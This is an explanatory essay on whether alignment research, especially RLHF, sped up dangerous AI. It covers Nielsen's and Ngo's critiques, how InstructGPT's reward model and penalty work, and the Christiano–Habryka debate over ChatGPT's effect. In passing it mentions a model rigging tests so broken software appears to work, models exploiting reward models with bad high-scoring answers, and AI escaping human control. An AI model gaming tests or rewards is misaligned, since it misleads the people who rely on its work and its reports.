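# Does alignment research hasten dangerous AI, and does it lose its value when catastrophe looks likely?

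## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, similarly define an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. Writing working software, for example, is a capability. Whether a model writes the software its user asked for, or rigs the tests so that broken software seems to work, is a question of alignment.

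Many people went into alignment research because they feared that AI far more able than humans would slip out of human control. Some give a catastrophe estimate, better known as p(doom), which is their probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. There are roughly two ways to try to prevent this. One is to do enough alignment research before the dangerous systems arrive. The other is a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. Governments would almost certainly have to do the enforcing.

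A person can back both. But some critics, several of them from inside the field, think alignment research works against itself. They say alignment methods made AI sellable, the sales drew in money and rivals, and the resulting race left less time to make powerful AI safe. People in the field call this kind of damage a capabilities externality, or spillover for short. It covers the capability progress, investment or competition that safety work causes as a by-product.

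### The five links

Critics rarely state the claim in full, but it has five steps, and any of them can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. Alignment methods make AI more useful and easier to sell.
2. The better product brings in money, users and rival developers.
3. Dangerous systems therefore arrive earlier than they would have.
4. The lost time would have added more to safety than the research did.
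5. A high catastrophe estimate makes the loss worse, so effort should go to a halt instead.

Few people dispute that alignment methods help sales, and people who want more alignment research use this as a selling point. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* responds to policymakers and investors who associate "safety" with compliance costs, arguing that alignment research is probably key to staying competitive. Those investors fear an alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time lost in making a system aligned. If aligning a system makes it better, the tax is negative. But a comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment work may improve products on average and still leave a safe version of some very powerful future system harder to build than a dangerous one. A chatbot that sells because it behaves well is therefore weak evidence that anyone is learning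 to make such a system safe.

Richard Ngo (2026) makes the fullest recent case that alignment research draws in money and rivals, in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, traces how people who called themselves alignment researchers at those two companies and at Anthropic built up large language models. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highest. He counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that have most accelerated AI. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied under Ngo's post. He grants that alignment progress speeds up commercial use and thinks this is basically inevitable. But he thinks developers compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and only secondarily on alignment.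 If he is right, much of the money would have come for capability alone.

Alignment research hastens dangerous AI only if dangerous systems arrive earlier than they would have without it. If RLHF brought on investment that would otherwise have come a year later, it sped up their arrival by at most a year, however large the investment, and by less if the later investors would have caught up quickly. Paul Christiano, who pioneered RLHF, has argued that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success. Other defenders argue that faster progress now partly means slower progress later, because a delay would leave an overhang of unused hardware, money or known methods that allows a sudden catch-up.

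Informed people disagree about the fourth link, which is also the hardest to test. Marks thinks the current state of AI safety could be much worse. For instance, models could reason in a form that people cannot read, whereas at present they write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language. He thinks things are not worse largely because developers built AI out of language models, a route that some safety researchers favoured on safety grounds. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of that to luck. He declines to do the full accounting because he does not believe anyone can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals. One commenter on Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, raises the simpler difficulty that advancing capabilities may just have been much easier than advancing alignment, in which case it is not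 clear that any feasible route had a better ratio between the two.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) gives some indication of what alignment research has achieved. It argues that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is the author's intuition, and the graphs don't plot real data. The post also doesn't separate what alignment researchers contributed from what came with more capable models, and both sides can cite it.

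The last step of the argument, from "we are probably doomed" to "stop doing alignment research", depends on more than the probability of catastrophe. It also depends on whether a halt is attainable and whether an extra year would lower that probability more than a better method would. Two people who both say 90% may still disagree about either question.

### Nielsen's argument

The strongest statement of the claim comes from Michael Nielsen, a writer and researcher at the Astera Institute who once worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos. He wrote a book on neural networks, took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, and then decided to stop working on neural networks. He has made the argument three times, and his position has become firmer.

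Nielsen (2023) makes the first version of the claim in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that performs far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist", and his example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that quickly learned racial slurs from its users. He thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be a minor story in the back pages of the newspapers. Techniques such as RLHF made AI attractive to customers, profitable for investors and palatable to governments. He compares them to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He concludes that it is a mistake to divide researchers into an alignment camp and a capabilities camp, because most concrete alignment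 work is capabilities work.

The fourth link is that the safety gained in exchange is small. Nielsen thinks so because it does not last, since people can strip the guardrails from a model far more easily than others can put them on. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The result applies most directly to models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own computers can make such retraining much harder. Nielsen replies that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, that ideas spread and computing gets cheaper, and that a small group can soon build what only a large company could build before. That seems right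 as a long-run tendency, but how long it takes matters a great deal if the research is meant to provide safety for a particular period.

In 2023 Nielsen said he was torn over whether people should stop doing practical alignment work. He thought it might hasten a disaster for a tiny improvement in the odds, but that those who refused would give up the kind of work in which researchers learn fastest, because they can test ideas on real systems.

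By April 2025 he was much less so, because he had changed his mind about the main danger. In the 2025 essay he argues that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever wields it. Deep understanding of nature is dual-use (quantum mechanics gave the world semiconductors and helped give it nuclear weapons), and a system that speeds up discovery may discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easy technology able to end humanity. A perfectly obedient AI would still discover such recipes, and the person it obeys may want them. He therefore considers alignment at best a subsidiary goal. Nielsen compares pursuing it to weightlifting by a swimmer with weak arms, which helps up to a point and then makes the swimmer worse.

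His central idea in that essay is "market-supplied safety". He argues that customers do not want a chatbot that insults them or ignores instructions, so companies already pay to align it with customers' wishes, and will pay more as they grow. Hardly anyone pays to keep dangerous technologies from spreading. In a June 2025 postscript he concludes that, at the margin, it almost never makes sense to work on safety that the market supplies, and that people should work on governance, a pause or slowdown, and new institutions. He proposes judging any piece of work by whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He also writes that much of the alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the odds of human extinction or something about as bad, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

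That postscript contains two arguments that are in tension. If capital always finds someone willing to do the work, then a researcher who turns down an alignment job at Anthropic slows nothing, because the next candidate takes it. That is a good reason to think one's time is better spent elsewhere, but it gives little support to the more serious charge that whoever accepts the job makes extinction more likely. That charge requires contributions that others would not soon have made, so it fits the pioneers better than the recent hire. By Nielsen's account, Christiano began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s, years before there was a significant chatbot market.

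The argument also depends heavily on the shift from control to power. A reader who thinks the chief danger is AI escaping human control will find the fourth link much weaker, since alignment research aims to prevent that. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, made a version of this objection. He argued that if the world is heading for a single dominant AI system, a "singleton", then whether that system is aligned matters more than almost anything. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and still well supplied. But he made a substantial concession, that alignment work has probably hastened a singleton while making one less likely to happen, and he calls the issue very complicated.

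Nielsen's most recent statement, *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk from that January, keeps the position and sharpens it. He now says that nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals. He also describes a feedback loop in which training more people in alignment speeds the adoption of AI, faster adoption leads to more people being trained, and each round entrenches the belief that losing control is the core threat. He wants work on making the world outside the system safe instead, which he calls external alignment. Societies dealt with fire this way, by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms rather than by designing safe matches, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on dealing with fire. He is also clearer about when markets supply safety. They do it well in aviation,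 where a crash hurts the airline immediately and in public, and badly with asbestos or carbon dioxide, where the harm comes late or falls on someone else.

He still counts technical alignment as part of the larger problem, since nobody wants AI systems going rogue. He also has doubts about his decision to stay out of AI development, and wonders whether working toward superintelligence might be the only way to help create a good future.

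Nielsen's argument does not use the fifth link. In 2023 he called the probability of doom a badly misleading concept, because the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made and because he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically. He steers people towards governance because hardly anyone funds it, and that reason holds whether one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 95%.

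### Three versions of the claim

People often confuse three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that some alignment research has done more harm than good. A stronger one is that most of it has. The strongest is that all of it does more harm than good once catastrophe is likely.

Ngo's evidence supports the mildest version of the claim. He names WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a model browse the web. Its staff justified it partly as a way to make models more honest, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo thinks this work was bad, but he praises other alignment research, including early work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, and still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important. He also says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world. His complaint is that people who set out to favour safety over capabilities and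 achieved the reverse should not be trusted with great power.

Nielsen is closer to the middle version, though his wording is mostly about the next person's choice of work, except in his verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether "most" is true also depends on whether one counts projects or adds up their effects. If a field had a hundred obscure projects with no effect and one RLHF, its typical project could be harmless while its total effect was harmful. The typical project matters for deciding whether a particular person should join the field, and the total effect matters for judging whether the field was a mistake.

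Neither of them holds the strongest version, and Nielsen explicitly rejects it. The mood behind it appears in the discussion under Ngo's post, where one commenter describes a lucrative job in capabilities as payment for hastening his own death and that of everyone he loves. But he is talking about capabilities jobs. Extending his point to all alignment research requires assuming that every kind of it speeds up AI enough to matter, including theoretical work that no company would pay for.

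Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a different objection, that better-aligned AI may be easier for people to misuse. This objection would hold even if alignment research had not hastened dangerous AI at all.

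## How did training on human feedback make AI sellable?

The charge that alignment research made AI easier to sell is mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they teach it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, which uses nearly all the computing power. In post-training, which includes RLHF, they adjust its behaviour with much smaller training runs.

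A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not what was requested. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, show this with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (learned numbers) that OpenAI released in 2020. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests. When they asked what a list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 got the code question right about half the time. But Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, found the weakness more generally. GPT-3 gave far fewer usable answers on most of their test sets when they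 removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts.

A patient programmer could work around this by putting a few solved examples before each request, but ordinary customers wouldn't. That made much of what GPT-3 could do hard to sell.

### The method, step by step

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors wrote the answers and most of the prompts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of this method. Imitation training treats every departure from the example answer alike, so it doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless synonym.

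So the team moved on to rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers experimenting with OpenAI's models, contractors saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them from best to worst. Four answers give six pairs to compare and nine give 36, so one ranking yields a lot of data. The team then trained a separate network of 6 billion parameters, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and output a single score. Training minimises this loss:

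$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the one they liked less, and $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, and $E$ is an average over the contractors' comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

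In a real post from the summarising study, a young man is nervous about his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach the next day, and wants tips. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring and do. Another model's summary adds that it is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous. If a rater prefers the fuller summary and the reward model currently scores it 1.2 and the other 0.2 (these scores are invented), the gap is 1. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the fuller one is then $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the preferred summary's score and lowers the other's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong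 outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the reward model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers about 31,000 prompts that need no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A small amount of human judgement can therefore guide training on as many answers as the developers have the computing power to score.

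The danger is that the reward model only imitates the raters, and only on the kinds of answer it has seen. A model that chases the score hard enough will find answers that score well and are bad. The team therefore charged the model for drifting away from where it started, and maximised:

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

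$\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model from the first step gives to it. $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for drifting from the supervised model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times more likely than the supervised one to write the fuller summary, which scores 1.2. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$, which leaves 0.9. A stranger summary scores 1.4, but the model is now a thousand times more likely than the supervised one to write it, so the penalty is 0.69 and only 0.71 is left. The fuller summary has the higher score after the penalty, although its raw score is lower.

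The term with $\gamma$ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They wanted to avoid this decline, a clear example of an alignment tax, because it gives developers a reason to use models that are less aligned and more capable. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the decline, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

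### From video games to a product

RLHF began with Atari games and simulated robots, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. The system learned most of the tasks from a few hours of this feedback at most, which covered less than 1% of its behavior. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a scoring formula. Learning from preferences and the reinforcement learning algorithms already existed, but the paper made them work together with a realistic amount of human time, using neural networks both to predict human preferences and to choose actions.

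Paul Christiano, the lead author, explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that his motive was alignment. He expected simple human feedback to fail eventually, because people cannot judge the work of very capable systems, and he wanted to study remedies such as having AI help the judges. All of those remedies involved learning from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. He tried the method on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, then built a team that finished a first version in 2019, while the company was working on GPT-2. The team had to build much of the infrastructure for it.

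According to Christiano, the 2020 summarising study was the first result that looked ready for a product. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of this advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of the larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

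InstructGPT extended this from one task to whatever customers asked for. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model more often than they preferred GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than that version. When InstructGPT and GPT-3 were compared directly at 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a helpful prompt, which two members of the team had found by competing for an hour each to write the best one. Careful prompting therefore recovered some of the gain, but not most of it.

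A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Many were written for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could disadvantage GPT-3, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Tuning GPT-3 on human feedback took about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining it. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised run (one of these is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second) and 60 for the reinforcement learning run, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. They concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This gave companies a commercial reason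 to do alignment work even if they had no interest in safety.

Much of what customers were buying was obedience. In training InstructGPT, the team put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and the model usually followed instructions even when that was harmful. It was about 25% less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. When working from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) records that by 2023 RLHF was part of the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

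### Did the models become more able, or easier to use?

Whether RLHF made models more capable matters for the critics' argument. If it did, it moved AI directly towards dangerous systems. If it only made existing abilities easier to reach, it could hasten those systems only indirectly, through the money and competition that a good product attracts. One way to tell is to give the untuned model all the help it needs and see whether the tuned model still does better.

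OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes close to that test. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and school exams. The model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and the company concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. RLHF did make GPT-4 much better at TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, where the untuned model had been only slightly better than its predecessor. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer generally matched how often the answer was right, but afterwards it matched much less well.

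Multiple-choice exams are a narrow test, though, and they suit the untuned model because it has to do little more than pick a letter. They leave out writing and brainstorming, which by Ouyang and colleagues' count made up about 57% of customers' use of the models. OpenAI also kept the details of GPT-4's training secret, so outsiders cannot tell what else post-training included.

A second comparison uses two of OpenAI's earlier models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. Ye and colleagues ran both on 21 sets of language tasks and found them comparable on most, with 003 worse at judging sentiment and at deciding whether two sentences mean the same. They conclude that RLHF makes answers more human-like but doesn't directly make the model better at the tasks. The detailed results are less reliable than that conclusion. The team tested 002 on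 up to a thousand examples from each set but 003 on all of them, and although they found 003 worse at matching sentences, they also report it as the best of the models on that task when it gets no worked examples. Commenters under Christiano's post pointed out that 003 might differ from 002 in other ways, including its pretraining data.

A bigger problem with using this pair to measure the effect of human feedback is that both models were trained with it. OpenAI tuned 002 partly on the model's own answers that contractors had rated seven out of seven. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human ratings. We can learn something from it about the reinforcement learning step, but very little about whether the ratings were worth collecting.

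Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put gains like these on a common scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much computing a developer would have needed in pretraining to get the same improvement. For InstructGPT at following instructions, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900, which they get by multiplying a gain of more than 30 from supervised tuning by one of more than 130 from the reinforcement learning that followed. On many standard tests of language ability, they find no gain.

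Davidson and colleagues rightly warn against taking the large number literally. RLHF trains models to produce answers that raters prefer, so measuring by raters' preference favors the method. The ratio can also be very large because more pretraining barely helps. Making GPT-3 bigger did little to stop it from answering a question with more questions, so almost any method that fixes this will look equivalent to an enormous pretraining run. The ratio doesn't imply that InstructGPT had the knowledge or reasoning of a model trained with 3,900 times as much computation.

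All three pieces of evidence are from 2022 and 2023, and they agree fairly well that in that period pretraining supplied most of the ability. Post-training let people use that ability without knowing how to draw it out, and made the models somewhat more truthful.

Christiano doubts that RLHF mattered much to ChatGPT's success. He thought supervised tuning worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations. In his view it took off because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because their makers could not stop them from saying outrageous things, which is Nielsen's point about Tay, and that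 RLHF gave much finer control. His best example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft attached to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile outbursts. Another forum writer guessed that Microsoft had tuned Sydney without RLHF. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply done the tuning badly, since other models without RLHF didn't share Sydney's faults.

Ouyang and colleagues' results partly support Habryka. Their raters preferred the full InstructGPT to the version with supervised tuning alone about 73% of the time, a large margin if training on human feedback adds little. But that supervised version had learned only from written demonstrations. The method behind text-davinci-002, which reuses the model's own best answers, may well have closed some of the gap. One commenter suggested that the two kinds of tuning differ modestly in the quality of their good answers,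 and more in how often they produce terrible ones. If so, tests of average quality would miss the difference that matters most to a company deciding whether to launch.

Even if Christiano is right about reinforcement learning, that only partly clears alignment research of hastening dangerous AI. OpenAI's alignment team built the whole pipeline, including hiring and training contractors, ranking answers and collecting customers' prompts. The supervised alternative also depended on people rating answers. But paying people to write example answers is an obvious idea, and a company with no alignment researchers could have had it.

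### Does today's training on checkable tasks descend from RLHF?

Until 2024, post-training mostly made models easier to use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, drew attention to a different kind of post-training, which also raises ability, at least on the kinds of task in the training. Developers have models attempt very large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results and code that must pass tests, and reward them when they succeed.

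Reasoning training is roughly the last step of RLHF with an automatic checker in place of the reward model. The model still writes many answers, the checker scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This similarity is the main reason to think reasoning training grew out of RLHF. If it did, critics can hold alignment research responsible for much more than a friendlier chatbot.

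Researchers took the algorithms for RLHF from existing reinforcement learning work. Christiano and colleagues say that once the reward predictor has produced its scores, any suitable algorithm can handle the traditional reinforcement learning problem that remains. They used two existing algorithms and kept mostly to settings already known to work on ordinary tasks. PPO, which the later language model work used, was also a general-purpose method. DeepSeek used a variant of PPO called GRPO, which drops the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer is likely to score.

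Researchers were also rewarding language models with automatic scores before they used RLHF on them. Stiennon and colleagues cite many papers that used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE and BLEU, two formulas that score a summary or translation by its overlap with human-written text. They argued that such formulas measure quality poorly, and people preferred the summaries they got by training on human judgements. But good automatic scores already existed for maths and code, such as whether a program passes its tests, and developers could use them without a theory of human preferences.

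Other researchers were training models on checked answers well before o1, and without RLHF. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 project in which a model wrote its own programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers trained the model on those that worked. They estimate that this improved the model as much as increasing its training compute more than 22 times would have, for about 0.04% of the original training cost. The training was supervised, though some people count this method as a simple form of reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also depend on writing out intermediate steps, which became popular in 2022 as a prompting technique that needed no extra training. On some maths tests, it helped a 62-billion-parameter model more than a ninefold increase in size did.

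The stronger connection is through engineering and people. Reinforcement learning on a large language model is fiddly and needs its own software, and Christiano says the RLHF team had to build much of it in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors has a single group called "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment". John Schulman, who developed PPO with colleagues, was its overall lead, and the group also included two alignment leads and engineers responsible for reinforcement learning infrastructure. OpenAI had been running PPO on its largest models for years, so it was in a good position to try a new reward.

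Later work also keeps the order of the RLHF stages. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) still puts supervised tuning before reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT did, but the two stages are less closely linked. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning refined the supervised model, and the penalty kept the final model close to it. In the 2025 paper, giving a model called Qwen3 more supervised examples substantially improved its scores after that stage but did not reliably improve its scores after reinforcement learning, and some kinds of supervised training left the final model much worse.

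*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning on maths problems to a model at different points in its pretraining, and measured how often at least one of several attempts at a problem was correct. Broadly, the better the model did on this before reinforcement learning, the better it did afterwards. This makes sense because a model that never finds a right answer gives the algorithm nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning also left scores on six general tests outside maths essentially unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered them by four to eight points on average. So in this experiment reinforcement learning added real ability in maths, but how much it could add depended on pretraining.

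The algorithms, automatic rewards and written-out reasoning originated outside RLHF, but OpenAI's software and practised staff came largely through it. How much that head start mattered depends on what Schulman and others like him would have done otherwise. Christiano thinks Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway and built RLHF or something as good. Habryka replies that Schulman had safety motives of his own, and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to sales. Cost would not have prevented the work, since the InstructGPT runs used under 2% as much computing as GPT-3.

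## How much sooner did this make dangerous AI arrive?

Someone would probably have trained chatbots on human ratings sooner or later, so the case against the people who did it first depends on how much time they saved everyone else. One of the few attempts to put numbers on this is an argument between Christiano and Habryka in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. It began in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their figures don't all answer the same question, because Christiano estimated both the effect of his own work at OpenAI, which he left at the start of 2021, and the effect of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT almost two years later.

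### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but that doesn't make them accurate. He calls them wild guesses, and they rest on his own sense of how much he contributed compared with everyone else in the field.

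Christiano had general reasons to expect a small effect. Alignment researchers were few, they weren't trying to speed anything up, and a crowded field gains less from each extra person. Another commenter objected that most machine learning researchers aren't trying to build human-level AI either, and that progress on capabilities is far easier than progress on alignment. Christiano replied that if capabilities are easy, they are easy for everybody, so the alignment researchers' share of the total doesn't grow. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the first objection. If only a few hundred people were pushing language models forward by 2020, alignment researchers may have been a large share of them. If ten of the top hundred were alignment researchers, each with an effect like Christiano's, together they would have brought powerful AI forward by about six weeks, assuming their effects add.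 Christiano thinks the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all is stronger than the case against their working on RLHF.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano thought this was totally unreasonable, because GPT-3, better chips, Google's choices, Microsoft's willingness to invest and OpenAI's existence had all affected investment too. He argued that if each got credit on Habryka's scale, the total would far exceed the investment there was to explain.

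Habryka and Christiano disagreed partly because they had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting everything that companies spend on AI, which he estimated at $200–500 billion for 2023. About $100 billion of this was for start-ups and other new organisations, and the rest was spending inside companies like Google. He thought the total might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on things like how well products did. That leaves $50–125 billion that depends on products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of it to have added $10 billion. He thought this was about right for easily the biggest AI product in years. $10 billion is 2–5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of that size.

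Christiano also conceded part of his point about credit. A hundred independent causes could each push investment $10 billion up or down and together typically leave it only about $100 billion from its expected level, because the squares of the effects add up ($100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$). Another commenter gave the example of a company that would not exist without both of its founders. Each founder is then responsible for all of the company's impact, so their separate contributions add up to twice the total. The same may be true of GPT-3, RLHF and the chat window. If ChatGPT needed all three, the importance of the other two does not make RLHF less responsible for it.

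It's harder to estimate how much sooner extra investment brings powerful AI. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring it forward by one to two weeks, and that a rise in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the investment ChatGPT attracted hastened powerful AI 3–5 times as much as other money in AI, because a good part of it would go directly to building general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, which raises the average.

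A simple model shows how much of the gap the weighting explains. Suppose that AI investment doubles every year, and that powerful AI arrives when investment reaches some fixed level. If a product launch makes investment larger by a fraction $x$ from then on, the industry reaches that level earlier by

$$\Delta t = \log_2(1+x)\ \text{years}$$

With $x$ between 2% and 5%, this comes to between 10 and 26 days, close to Christiano's one to four weeks. If we count the $10 billion as $30–50 billion, $x$ becomes 6–25% and the speedup is 31 to 118 days, or roughly 4 to 17 weeks, which covers Habryka's range. Both results double if investment takes two years to double, but the ratio between them stays the same. So the two men disagree mostly about whether a dollar that ChatGPT attracted hastened powerful AI as much as one ordinary AI dollar or about four. Habryka had little evidence for four. He adapted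 the figure from his older guess that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten powerful AI as a dollar spent on trying to build it, and he said he was hugely uncertain about that.

The $200–500 billion estimate is also doubtful. One commenter calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, every company would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. He found this hard to believe and guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations, the total would be $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it. But the smaller total doesn't clearly help Habryka, since it is also harder to believe that one product could move that much money in a smaller industry.

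All these estimates in weeks are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figure for RLHF would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have worked about as well, which would make RLHF's share of his one to four weeks close to zero.

In another comment, Habryka said he had raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after seeing a Reuters report on its user numbers. The bank UBS had estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch, faster than any earlier consumer application. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was enormously popular, but we can't tell from it whether a similar product would have been just as popular six months later.

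### The race

Christiano suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more than the weeks of speedup. Habryka was most worried about the number of companies. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the organisations then leading the field, and that regulating AI would be much harder with both of them racing to build it. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, Elon Musk was also reportedly approaching researchers about a new laboratory to rival it.

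One commenter doubted the part about regulation. Large companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, so Google and Microsoft might back regulation that slowed progress and protected their lead. Sudden breakthroughs might also frighten the public into supporting regulation. This is plausible, so ChatGPT's effect on the politics of AI could have gone either way. But it doesn't do much to answer the worry about carelessness, because a company that fears losing its main business to a rival has a strong reason to launch early, whatever rules it would like to see later.

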